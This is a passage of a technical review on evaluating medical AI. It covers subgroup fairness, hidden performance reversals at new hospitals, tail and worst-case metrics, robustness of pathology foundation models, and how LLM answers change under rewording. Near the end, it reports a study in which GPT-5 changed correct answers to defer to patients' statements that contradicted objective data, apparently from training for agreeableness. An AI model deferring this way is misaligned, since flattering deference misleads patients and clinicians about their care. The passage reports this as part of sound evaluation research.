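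The published p-value for the comparison between selection rules, about 10⁻⁹³, is too small to be credible. With 42 results for each rule, the test can't give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴. The analysis apparently treated 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate observations. The 42 results also share models and patients, so the real evidence is much weaker. The rule is promising, but the study doesn't establish that it would work at most hospitals.

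### Should a model know a patient's group?

Later work supports reducing demographic information in a model but not removing all of it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. The first is for a model's features to have the same distribution in every group. A model that meets this goal gives positive results to the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity.

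Flagging the same share of patients in each group causes errors when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group A have a disease and 50 of 1,000 in group B do. If the model flags 150 patients in each group, it must miss at least 50 sick patients in group A and raise at least 100 false alarms in group B.

The second goal is for the features to have the same distribution in every group among sick patients, and likewise among healthy patients. Sensitivity and false positive rate are then equal across groups at any threshold. Parikh and colleagues prove that this kind of equality still holds when the groups' base rates change, while the first kind generally doesn't. The proof assumes that sick patients' images in each group look the same as before, and that healthy patients' images do too, which new equipment can make false.

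They tested both goals on CheXpert after removing half of the women with the condition from the data. For fluid in the lungs, the error-rate gap between the sexes fell from 0.10 to 0.05 under the first goal and to 0.02 under the second. AUROC fell by only 0.01 in both cases, but the difference in calibration between the sexes rose from 0.01 to 0.10 under the first goal and to 0.07 under the second.

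The first goal may have helped only because the method didn't fully achieve it. A classifier could still identify a patient's sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.98. On a Dutch non-medical dataset, where the method removed nearly all the information about group membership, the error-rate gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The 2024 study's rule of choosing the model that reveals least about its patients may therefore work well when every candidate still reveals a lot, but badly when one reveals almost nothing.

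Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also found that erasing some of the information about age, sex and race narrowed age gaps in underdiagnosis. They tested this only on patients from the same hospital, so their result isn't evidence that the improvement would hold at another.

### Corrections and extra data can fail to transfer

A correction that narrows a gap at one hospital may not help at another. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline the heart on MRI scans. Showing the model more scans from the smaller group during training narrowed the racial gap on the original data but not on outside data, where the ordinary model had no significant racial bias. Cropping the images around the heart improved results for both groups. Cropping may transfer better because it removes irrelevant parts of the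 image instead of adjusting for the mix of patients at one site.

Retraining may not close a gap either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* applied a model developed elsewhere to patients at the US Veterans Health Administration to predict prolonged opioid use. Retraining raised the model's AUROC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with previous opioid exposure and those with severe additional illnesses.

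Adding data from elsewhere has unpredictable effects. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) combined intensive-care data from different sources and found that the effect on performance varied widely between racial groups. In one case, performance for Hispanic patients fell by more than it rose for any other group.

### Can a good average hide a reversal?

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) explains when developers can simply choose the model with the best accuracy at home, as many researchers previously thought they could. If accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere lie close to a straight line across many models, the best model at home should also be among the best elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets where models with higher accuracy at home tended to have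 lower accuracy elsewhere. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases by testing too narrow a selection of models.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals hidden inside a good average. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the home data. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four datasets to tell images with a finding from those without one.
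2. Measure each model's accuracy on home images not used in training.
3. Run every model on images from a new site, in this case 71,433 from MIMIC-CXR, and record which ones it gets right.
4. Divide the models at random, with 60% for the search, 20% for choosing its settings and 20% for the final test.
5. Search for a subset of the new images, of a chosen size, on which models with higher home accuracy have lower accuracy. The search gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation as negative as possible.
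6. Calculate the correlation on that subset for the models kept for the final test.

The correlation between accuracy at the home site and accuracy at the new site was 0.86 on all the MIMIC-CXR images, but −0.60 on a subset of about 55,000 of them (77%).

A small example shows how both can be true:

| Model | Home accuracy | Accuracy on a subset (75% of new images) | Accuracy on the other 25% | Accuracy on all new images |
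|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.795 |

Model 3 performs best at the original hospital and best overall at the new one, but worst on three-quarters of the new hospital's images. Performance at the two hospitals is still positively correlated overall because the models differ much more on the remaining quarter.

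Salaudeen and colleagues also trained 944 models to recognise tumours in Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals, and kept the images from two for testing. The table comes from their detailed results, where the chest X-ray correlation is weaker than the −0.60 above. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with unusually high or low accuracy affect it less.

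| New site | Images in subset | Correlation, all images | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |

The result for hospital 5 is weak. Its rank correlation is positive, so a minority of models with unusual accuracy probably caused the apparent reversal. The chest X-ray result is stronger, especially for smaller subsets. With 30,000 images, both correlations were −0.99.

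### What the controls rule out

The search selected images that produced a reversal, so finding one isn't surprising. With tens of thousands of images to choose from, it could pick ones that particular models happened to get wrong. Testing on other models is a good check because those accidental mistakes wouldn't recur. The reversal also persisted, though its strength differed, when the models used for the search and the test had different basic designs.

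Random subsets of 55,000 chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so a smaller sample does not cause the reversal. The 55,000 images that models most often got wrong also had a correlation of 0.84, so the reversal isn't simply caused by choosing difficult images. This check is less decisive for smaller subsets, because the correlation was −0.44 among the 7,500 most misclassified images.

One possible explanation is that the models learned misleading cues from the home hospitals' images, such as a mark that one hospital adds to its X-rays. Another is that the hospitals label images differently. A model that learns the home hospitals' labelling habits very well would seem to do worse wherever MIMIC-CXR's labelling differs. The controls don't distinguish between these explanations.

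The results also don't show whether the reversal would occur in new patients. The researchers kept some models out of the search but didn't set aside any images, so they tested the final models on the same images that the search had selected. They could have repeated the test on other MIMIC-CXR images, but they would first have needed a rule for deciding which images belonged to the subset.

The subset's known characteristics don't provide such a rule. Salaudeen and colleagues report that better models did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area. But the label "pleural other" applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all images, a difference far too small to identify who is in the subset. A proper test would compare the models on new patients from a group chosen in advance, such as patients with a particular pleural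 condition.

The search only requires average accuracy across the subset to fall as home accuracy rises, so better models need not do worse on every one of the 55,000 images. Once the search has found images on which better models do much worse, it can add others on which they do slightly better, until the two effects nearly cancel out. With 60,000 images, the correlation was close to zero.

### Choosing a model for a new hospital

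In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Model 3 shows that this is possible, but a negative correlation across hundreds of models doesn't show that the top model came last or how many extra mistakes the better models made.

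The model with the best average may still be a reasonable choice even if the reversal is real. Among 1,000 new patients, model 3 would make about 30 more errors than model 1 in the subset and 100 fewer outside it. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is in the subset and how much harm the errors do. If the subset is a recognisable group, such as patients with pleural disease, the hospital could use model 1 for them and model 3 for everyone else. If nobody can tell in advance who belongs to it, the hospital has to use one model for everyone, and model 3 is the better choice unless its errors are more harmful.

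Average performance at the hospital where a model was developed is a reasonable way to shortlist models, but a hospital should base its final choice on results for its own patients, including groups it named before testing. This testing takes a lot of data, so a smaller hospital may need to pool results with others that have similar patients and equipment.

Local results can also understate how well a model works for the patients it was designed for. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found that a model that had seemed to transfer poorly could be judged differently when tested only on outside patients who resembled those in the development data. Comparing results with and without this selection helps a developer find out why performance fell. A hospital that plans to use the model for everyone still needs the unselected results, because they include patients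 unlike those in the development data.

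## How is performance on the worst-served individual patients measured?

A model can do well in every group a hospital tests and still serve some patients badly, because each group's result is an average. Measuring results for individuals is difficult when the model makes only one yes-or-no prediction about each patient, because a single right or wrong prediction isn't enough to calculate that patient's error rate.

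Ranking patients from worst- to best-served and measuring the error rate among the worst-served adds no information beyond the average error rate. If a model is 90% accurate, the worst-served tenth of patients are those it got wrong, and the same is true of every other model that is 90% accurate. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that the error rate in the worst-served share of patients is the overall error rate divided by that share, up to a maximum of 100%.

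A tester needs a finer measure for each patient. One option is a graded score, such as the Dice score or the difference between a predicted risk and the outcome. Another is to test the same patient repeatedly, as in the study of the wearable seizure alarm, but a few repeats are not enough. If an alarm catches 90% of seizures in every patient, and each patient has two seizures, it will still miss at least one seizure in 19% of patients by chance. A third option is to estimate a patient's error rate from the results of similar patients.

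Error rates for individuals also become meaningful if the prediction itself is partly random. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right about any given patient. If a computer picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no patient faces more than a 20% chance of an error. The error rate in the worst-served tenth falls from 100% with a single model to 20%. Average accuracy is still 90%, so random selection shares the risk more evenly without reducing the expected number of errors.

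### Why the single worst case is a poor measure

When each patient gets a graded score, the obvious measure is the lowest score, but it depends heavily on the size of the test set. Suppose a model misses the tumour completely in one patient in 200. A test set of 50 patients has a 22% chance of including at least one such patient, while a test set of 1,000 has a 99% chance. The model would therefore usually look much safer in the smaller study.

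The lowest score may also have little to do with the model. If an annotator outlined the wrong structure, even a perfect model would score close to zero. Other scans are hard for any model. *Training Robust T1-Weighted Magnetic Resonance Imaging Liver Segmentation Models* examined the lowest-scoring scan for each of three models on several datasets. On one dataset, all three did worst on the same scan, in which the liver and spleen were similarly bright, with no clear boundary between them. The worst case can help a developer understand why a model fails, but it is a poor basis for comparing models.

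### Percentiles, safety limits and tail means

Three other measures depend less on any single patient. A low percentile is the score that a given share of patients fall at or below. The share below a safety limit is the proportion of patients whose results are too poor to use. The tail mean is the average result for the worst-served fraction of patients.

Suppose one model has Dice scores of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.60 and 0.34 in ten patients, while another scores 0.83 in all ten:

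| Measure | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.915 | 0.83 |
| 20th percentile (second-lowest score) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Share below a limit of 0.70 | 20% | 0% |
| Tail mean (worst fifth) | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The means are identical, and the median makes the uneven model look better. The other measures reveal the two badly served patients, but only the tail mean fully reflects how bad their results are. If the lowest score fell from 0.34 to zero, the tail mean would drop to 0.30, but the 20th percentile and the share below 0.70 would not change.

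Competitions have used low percentiles for some time. The *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020), for programs that outline surgical instruments, ranked entries separately for accuracy and robustness, using the 5th percentile for robustness. *Segmenting Medical Instruments in Minimally Invasive Surgeries using AttentionMask* (2022), which uses the same measure, points out that a program can get a result of 0.00 without missing every instrument. The result means that at least about 5% of cases scored zero, so a program that fails on 6% of cases ties with one that fails on 60%. Their means over the worst 5% of cases would also tie, but the share of cases scoring zero would distinguish them.

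These measures can change how we judge a model that does well on average. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report tests at 32 institutions of programs that outline brain tumours. The programs generalised well on average, but their worst results showed that they failed on particular kinds of data.

Tail measures need large test sets, since the worst tenth of 200 patients is only 20 people. Small test sets also tend to make the tail mean look too good. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the true mean of the worst tenth is 0.05. With ten patients, the worst tenth is one person, whose expected score is 0.09. With 100 patients, the expected tail mean is 0.054. When several groups are compared, chance instead tends to make the worst group's score look too low.

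### How the tail limits the gap for hidden groups

The tail mean also gives an upper limit on how badly a model serves any sufficiently large group on average, even one that nobody has labelled. If performance is measured as a loss, where higher is worse (such as one minus the Dice score), no group that makes up at least a given share of the patients can have a higher average loss than the worst-served patients who make up exactly that share.

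To prove this, let k be the number of patients in the worst-served share, and take any group of m patients, where m is at least k:

1. The group's average loss can't be higher than the average of the m highest losses in the whole test set.
2. Those m losses are the k highest plus some others, none of which is higher than any of the k. Including the others can't raise the average.
3. The group's average loss is therefore no higher than the average of the k highest losses.

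In the example, the worst fifth has a mean Dice score of 0.47. Any group of two or more of the ten patients therefore has a mean of at least 0.47, whether its members share a scanner, a disease subtype or something no one recorded.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use a more general version of this result. The tail mean of the losses is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, and for a share α it equals:

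η + (average of the amounts by which losses exceed η) ÷ α

Here η is the loss at the edge of the worst-served share, and patients whose losses are below η count as zero in the average. In the example, α is 0.2 and η is 0.40. Only one patient's loss exceeds 0.40, by 0.26, so the average excess over all ten patients is 0.026. The formula gives 0.40 + 0.026 ÷ 0.2 = 0.53, which corresponds to the Dice score of 0.47.

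A tester can also start from the lowest acceptable average and work out which groups are certain to reach it. If the minimum is a mean Dice score of 0.70, the four worst-served patients fall below it, with an average of 0.68, but the five worst-served average 0.73. Every group containing at least half of the patients tested therefore meets the minimum, while a smaller group might not. For new patients, the tester must also allow for sampling error.

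### Why this limit can be too pessimistic

The worst-served patients may have nothing in common except their bad results. If a model has the same 10% chance of being wrong about every patient, no recognisable group is served worse than any other, yet the worst-served tenth of a test set will have an error rate of about 100%. That figure is still a correct limit on how badly a group can be served, but it is useless because no group's error rate could be much higher.

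Li, Namkoong and Xia avoid this problem by using similar patients to estimate each person's expected loss:

1. Choose the characteristics that may define a group, such as age, race and other illnesses.
2. Divide the test patients into several parts. Using all but one part, train a second model to predict the loss from those characteristics.
3. In the remaining part, find the patients with the highest predicted losses and calculate the tail mean of the predictions.
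4. Add the average difference between those patients' actual and predicted losses, to correct for mistakes by the second model.
5. Repeat with each part in turn, and average the results.

When every patient has the same 10% chance of an error, the predictions and the tail mean should all be close to 10%. The result depends on the characteristics chosen in step 1. Using only age could miss a problem that affects older patients of one race. The most pessimistic result comes from using everything known about a patient, including the correct answer.

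The researchers tested this method on models that predict the best dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. That dose can differ tenfold between patients, and the wrong one can be dangerous. They used data from 4,788 patients and let any recorded characteristic, including genetic markers, define a group. Errors were measured on the square root of the dose. In the worst-served 5%, the expected squared error was as much as six times the average, which corresponds to a typical error about 2.4 times as large.

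Poor performance in the tail doesn't prove that the model is at fault. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable result can differ between groups of patients, which makes it hard to define the worst case. All four types of warfarin model did much worse in the tail, where the simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones. This suggests that those patients' doses were hard to predict from the available data, although all four models could share a weakness.

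Tail results can still help a developer choose between models. In another test, on satellite images, Li, Namkoong and Xia compared four models that were 59% to 61% accurate. The model with the best tail results was 56% accurate on images from later years, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate, compared with 31% to 33% for the others. This is encouraging, but it is only one non-medical comparison.

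### A robustness margin for pathology images

Pathology researchers have developed a way to give each image a graded score without needing a diagnosis. Pathologists look for cancer in thin, stained slices of tissue. A pathology foundation model divides a scanned slice into small tiles and turns each tile into a vector. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a model may give similar vectors to tumour and normal tissue from the same hospital.

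de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced the Robustness Index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* to measure this problem. They looked at the 50 tiles with the most similar vectors to each tile (its nearest neighbours). The index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same medical centre, with both counts added up over all tiles. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

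Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre count in both the numerator and the denominator of this ratio, which pulls it towards 1. Suppose 40 of a tile's 50 neighbours share both, eight share only the cancer type and two share only the centre. The index is then 48 ÷ 42, or 1.14. A later version counts only the ten neighbours that share exactly one of the two. Eight of those share the cancer type, which gives 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

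The later version is part of PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 types of tissue or cancer from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduced the benchmark, found weaknesses in all 20 models it tested, and showed that such weaknesses can cause major diagnostic errors.

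Both versions produce one number for the whole dataset, so they can't identify the worst-served tiles. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) also point out that the later version leaves out any tile with no neighbours of the kinds it counts. On the Camelyon lymph-node images, that version used only 10% to 46% of the tiles, depending on the model.

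Their alternative gives every tile a margin:

1. Find the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from a different centre, and calculate their average distance, S.
2. Find the five nearest tiles with a different tissue type from the same centre, and calculate their average distance, D. Both steps exclude tiles from the same slide.
3. Calculate the margin, (D − S) ÷ (D + S).

The margin lies between −1 and 1. If S is 0.2 and D is 0.3, the margin is 0.20, which means the tile is closer to matching tissue from another centre than to different tissue from its own centre. If S is 0.3 and D is 0.2, the margin is −0.20.

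The table shows results for five of the 20 models on 20,400 Camelyon tiles, half tumour and half normal. The last column shows how often a tile's nearest neighbours correctly indicate whether it contains tumour.

| Model | Median margin | Share at or below zero | Mean of worst tenth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 | 98.8% |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 | 97.1% |
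| GenBio-PathFM | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 | 98.3% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.05 | 31.5% | −0.15 | 98.2% |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 | 97.1% |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has almost 2,000 more tiles at or below zero because its margins are more spread out. If both sets of margins were normally distributed around 0.20, the shares of tiles at or below zero would imply standard deviations of about 0.18 for Virchow2 and 0.26 for CONCH.

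Different measures of the tail can also rank models differently. CONCH has fewer tiles at or below zero than H-optimus-0, but its worst tenth of tiles scores worse. Rankings also depend on how much of the tail is measured. On images of the oesophagus, the rank correlation between the models' results for the worst 5% and the worst 20% of tiles was only 0.73.

Nearly all of Hibou-L's margins are negative, yet it is as accurate as CONCH, so a negative margin does not imply a wrong diagnosis. This is possible because most of a tile's nearest neighbours share both its tissue type and its centre, and the margin excludes them. Negative margins become dangerous when a developer trains a diagnostic model on data in which one hospital supplied most of the tumours, because the model may then learn to recognise the hospital.

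Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on data in which the link between centre and diagnosis grew steadily stronger. Foundation models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets and 0.64 to 0.85 at centres not used in training. But the PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well. The test also compared whole models, so it doesn't show that the tiles with the lowest margins are the ones a classifier gets wrong.

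The margins also describe tiles rather than patients, so the 12.9% of Virchow2's tiles with margins at or below zero could come from a few patients or from nearly all of them. The method requires a label for whatever might mislead the model, such as the medical centre, so it can't detect an unknown confounder.

### Variation within groups

A group's average can improve while its worst-served patients see little benefit, or the reverse. *DuetMoE*, by Tian, Park and colleagues (2026), is one of the few studies to report results for both the group average and the worst-served patients. It introduces two models that process images differently depending on the patient's group. The first, DuetMoE, also uses each patient's clinical record. The second, DuetMoE+, doesn't need these records, and its training gives more weight to the patients with the worst results in each group.

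The researchers compared both with an earlier model, dMoE, which also adapts to the group but has neither feature. One task was to outline the area to treat with radiotherapy in men with prostate cancer. The table shows Dice scores for dMoE, followed by those for the new model:

| New model | Group | Patients | Mean | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuetMoE+ | Tumour stage T1 | 11 | 0.718 → 0.757 | 0.625 → 0.740 |
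| DuetMoE+ | Tumour stage T2 | 129 | 0.586 → 0.621 | 0.437 → 0.488 |
| DuetMoE | Hospital GN | 119 | 0.693 → 0.723 | 0.614 → 0.692 |

The 25th percentile rose by more than the mean in all three groups. The largest rise, 11.5 percentage points, is the least reliable, because the 25th percentile of 11 patients depends on only three or four of them. Mean scores fell slightly for the other two stages, from 0.693 to 0.688 in 114 patients at stage T3 and from 0.778 to 0.758 in 21 patients at stage T4.

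The eye images provide better evidence because the groups are larger. They come from the dataset used in *FairSeg*, and the task was to outline the optic cup. The lowest tenth contains 17 Asian, 30 Black and 154 White patients:

| Group | Patients | Rise in mean Dice score of lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 169 | 6.5 points |
| Black | 299 | 8.4 points |
| White | 1,532 | 1.4 points |

A rise of 8.4 points in a tenth of a group adds only 0.84 points to the group's mean, so it is easy to miss in group averages. However, the researchers ranked patients separately for each model, so the lowest tenth may contain different people before and after. The results therefore show that the lowest scores improved, but not whether the same patients benefited.

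Results were uneven on a third task, detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans. With the false positive rate held at 10%, DuetMoE caught 32 of 47 cancers at one hospital, compared with 27 for dMoE. At a second hospital, both caught 11 of 16. At a third, DuetMoE caught 4 of 22, compared with 7 for dMoE. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers present the figures as evidence about patients within each hospital, but the share of cancers caught is an average over a group and doesn't show how results vary between its members.

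The study also varied how strongly DuetMoE+ focuses on patients with poor results. Across six settings, the overall Dice score for the optic cup stayed between 0.859 and 0.863, while the mean for the lowest-scoring tenth of patients in the worst-served racial group ranged from 0.481 to 0.524. The overall score therefore gives almost no basis for choosing among these settings. But the researchers trained the model only once at each setting, so some of the variation in the lowest tenth may be due to chance. At a seventh setting, with an even stronger focus, the model failed almost completely, with an overall score of 0.068.

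### Separating hard, rare and mislabelled cases

To compare corner cases with other patients, a tester must first decide which cases count. Choosing the cases where the model did worst guarantees a gap, even if chance alone caused the bad results. It is better to choose them without the model's results, for example by asking doctors to list unusual anatomy or measuring how much each image differs from the training images.

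Some methods instead give each training case a difficulty score, based on how slowly a model learns it, how uncertain the model is about it or how far it lies from other cases. But a high score can have several causes. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes mislabelled cases, outliers that don't belong to the same kind of data (such as a knee X-ray among chest X-rays), and atypical cases that are rare but valid (such as a chest X-ray of someone whose heart is on the right side).

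Seedat and colleagues found that researchers had tested many of these methods on only one kind of difficulty, usually labels changed at random. Real labelling errors are less random, because a doctor is more likely to overlook a faint pneumonia than an obvious one. Seedat and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight kinds of difficulty and found that performance depended on the kind of difficulty. A method that is good at finding random label errors may therefore be bad at finding rare patients.

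A difficulty score can direct experts to cases worth checking, but working out the cause takes more evidence:

| Kind of case | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Experts who haven't seen the label agree with each other but not with the label | Correct the label |
| Rare | Experts agree with the label, but the training data contain few similar cases | Collect more cases like it |
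| Hard | Experts disagree with each other, or several models fail despite many similar training cases | Use another test or refer the patient to a specialist |
| Outlier | The image shows the wrong body part or the file is damaged | Screen out such images before the model analyses them |

A case can belong to more than one category, since doctors are more likely to mislabel a rare disease. Seedat and colleagues, who count noisy images as outliers, suggest that developers consider removing outliers from a dataset. But if a hospital will use a model on blurred scans, removing them from the test set would hide a real weakness.

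Mislabelled cases can make up a large share of the tail even when they are rare overall. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the wrong label, and a model classifies 97% of patients correctly, whether or not their labels are right. About 19 of its correct answers will be counted as errors because the label is wrong, and it will make about 29 real mistakes among the other patients. The 2% of labels that are wrong therefore account for about 40% of the model's apparent errors.

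Rechecking only the apparent errors introduces its own bias. For yes-or-no predictions, each correction can turn an apparent error into a success, but the tester will never find cases where the model repeated a doctor's mistake. Experts should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases the model seemed to get right.

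## Does a patient's result survive changes that should not affect it?

A doctor might write "myocardial infarction" or "heart attack" in a patient's notes, and a model should give the same answer either way. To test this, a tester takes cases with known answers, changes each one in ways that leave the correct answer the same, and runs the model on every version. Each patient then has several results, so the tester can find patients whose answers are unreliable even when the model outputs only yes or no.

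The tester should record how much average accuracy changes, how often the answer changes, and whether any version turns a right answer wrong. These can differ widely. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the tester rewords each question once:

| Original answer, then answer after rewording | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 62 |
| Right, then wrong | 8 |
| Wrong, then right | 8 |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 4 |
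| Same wrong answer both times | 18 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but 20 answers change, including eight that go from right to wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found this pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the systems' accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

Two models can also change the same number of answers but lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) added a false health claim to each of 300 questions, with a warning that the evidence didn't support it. Two small language models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Qwen 2.5 7B, each changed about 19.5% of their answers. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 6 for Qwen, because more of the answers Qwen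 changed were already wrong. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on average across four models.

### Why the number of versions matters

The more versions a tester tries, the more likely at least one is to change the answer. If each version independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that a case changes at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n versions. At the other extreme, the same 5% of cases might change under every version:

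| Versions of each case | Cases that change at least once, if changes are independent | If the same cases always change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |

Real models fall in between. A worst-case score from ten versions therefore can't be compared with one from three, even for the same model. A tester who has the detailed results can fix this by repeatedly drawing three of the ten versions at random. If one of the ten changes the answer, a random three will include it 30% of the time. If two do, a random three will include at least one of them 53% of the time.

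The kinds of change must also match, because some are much harder for models than others. For graded results such as Dice scores, the tail measures described earlier lose less information than counting changed answers.

### Sixteen small models and 1,761 rewordings

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful tests of this kind. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had a language model reword each question in ten ways. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 passed checks that they kept the original meaning, or about nine per question. The researchers tested 16 open models, seven general-purpose and nine medical versions, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

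For each question, they calculated two scores:

- Variation sensitivity = rewordings that change the answer ÷ all rewordings of the question
- Worst-case instability = (1 if the model is right on at least one version, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right on every version, otherwise 0)

Both count the original question's answer as the starting point or as one of the versions. If a model answers the original correctly and two of nine rewordings lead it to a wrong answer, its sensitivity on that question is 0.22 and its instability is 1. Averaged over questions, sensitivity ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, and instability from 15% to 37%. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and instability for five of the models:

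| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA instability | DiagnosisQA accuracy | DiagnosisQA instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 29% | 15% | 46% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% | 18% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 26% | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56% | 32% | 73% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 8B Biomedical | 72% | 37% | 77% | 18% |

On MedQA, the least accurate model looks the most stable and the most accurate looks the least stable, partly because the instability score also counts wrong answers that become right. A model that got every version of every question wrong would score zero, the best possible score.

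A better measure for patients is the share of questions that a model gets right on every version. Alkaeed and colleagues don't report it, but their figures put limits on it. The biomedical model got 72% of the original MedQA questions right and was unstable on 37%. Even if it originally got all the unstable ones right, it would still be right on every version of at least 35% of the questions. The smallest model can't exceed 29%, its accuracy on the originals. The biomedical model is therefore more dependable than the smallest one, even though it has the worst instability score.

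Changed answers were concentrated in certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B had a mean sensitivity of 0.07 on DiagnosisQA, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across questions, compared with about 0.09 if the changes had been independent. Confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust. One model was right on 40% of the MedQA questions with an average confidence of 90%.

Reframing the question and switching from clinical to everyday language changed answers most often, while abbreviations mattered less. Giving a model medical training made no consistent difference. One of 14 comparisons between a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart showed a significant difference in sensitivity to these changes, about what chance would produce.

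Some of the instability came from running the models in a compressed form that saves memory. When the researchers reran Llama 3.1 8B at full precision, its instability on DiagnosisQA fell from 20% to 12%. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

### Newer models and random variation

Much larger models can change their answers too, even when the input stays the same. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested whether an added instruction makes models less overconfident when a case lacks important information. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five times on identical inputs, with a setting that makes the output partly random. The instruction helped substantially in every run, but only 68% of cases received the same label all five times. A 7% or 8% chance of a different label in each run would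 be enough to produce that figure.

A tester therefore needs to run the unchanged input several times before attributing a different answer to rewording. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Two runs on the same question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a change rate of 18% after rewording would be no evidence that the wording mattered.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested a harder change by adding patient statements that contradicted objective data. GPT-5 changed its answer in nine cases. Three other leading models all stayed correct in five of those cases, so those five weren't simply too difficult. The study suggests that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients. This is plausible, but the study infers it from the model's answers rather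 than from a comparison with differently trained versions.

All these models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so their error rates may not apply to current systems. Tests of any model that gives partly random answers will still need to separate the effect of a rewording from random variation.

### Checking that the meaning stays the same

A rewording that accidentally changes the correct answer makes a good model look unstable. If 1% of rewordings do this, a perfect model tested on ten rewordings per question will appear to fail on about 10% of questions. Rewordings therefore need much more careful checking when they are used to measure worst-case performance than when they are used to measure average accuracy.

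Software that measures how similar two sentences are isn't enough. As Alkaeed and colleagues point out, "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may receive a high similarity score. They instead used models trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and applied several checks:

1. Each of three models judged whether the original implied the rewording and whether the rewording implied the original. At least two of the three had to find that both were true, with a probability of 0.85 or more. This left 1,776 rewordings.
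2. Two language models looked for changes in diagnosis, medication, symptoms, test results or context, and rejected 23.
3. A doctor reviewed the rewordings without seeing those verdicts, then reconsidered the ones the language models had rejected. The doctor restored eight and confirmed that the other 15 should go.

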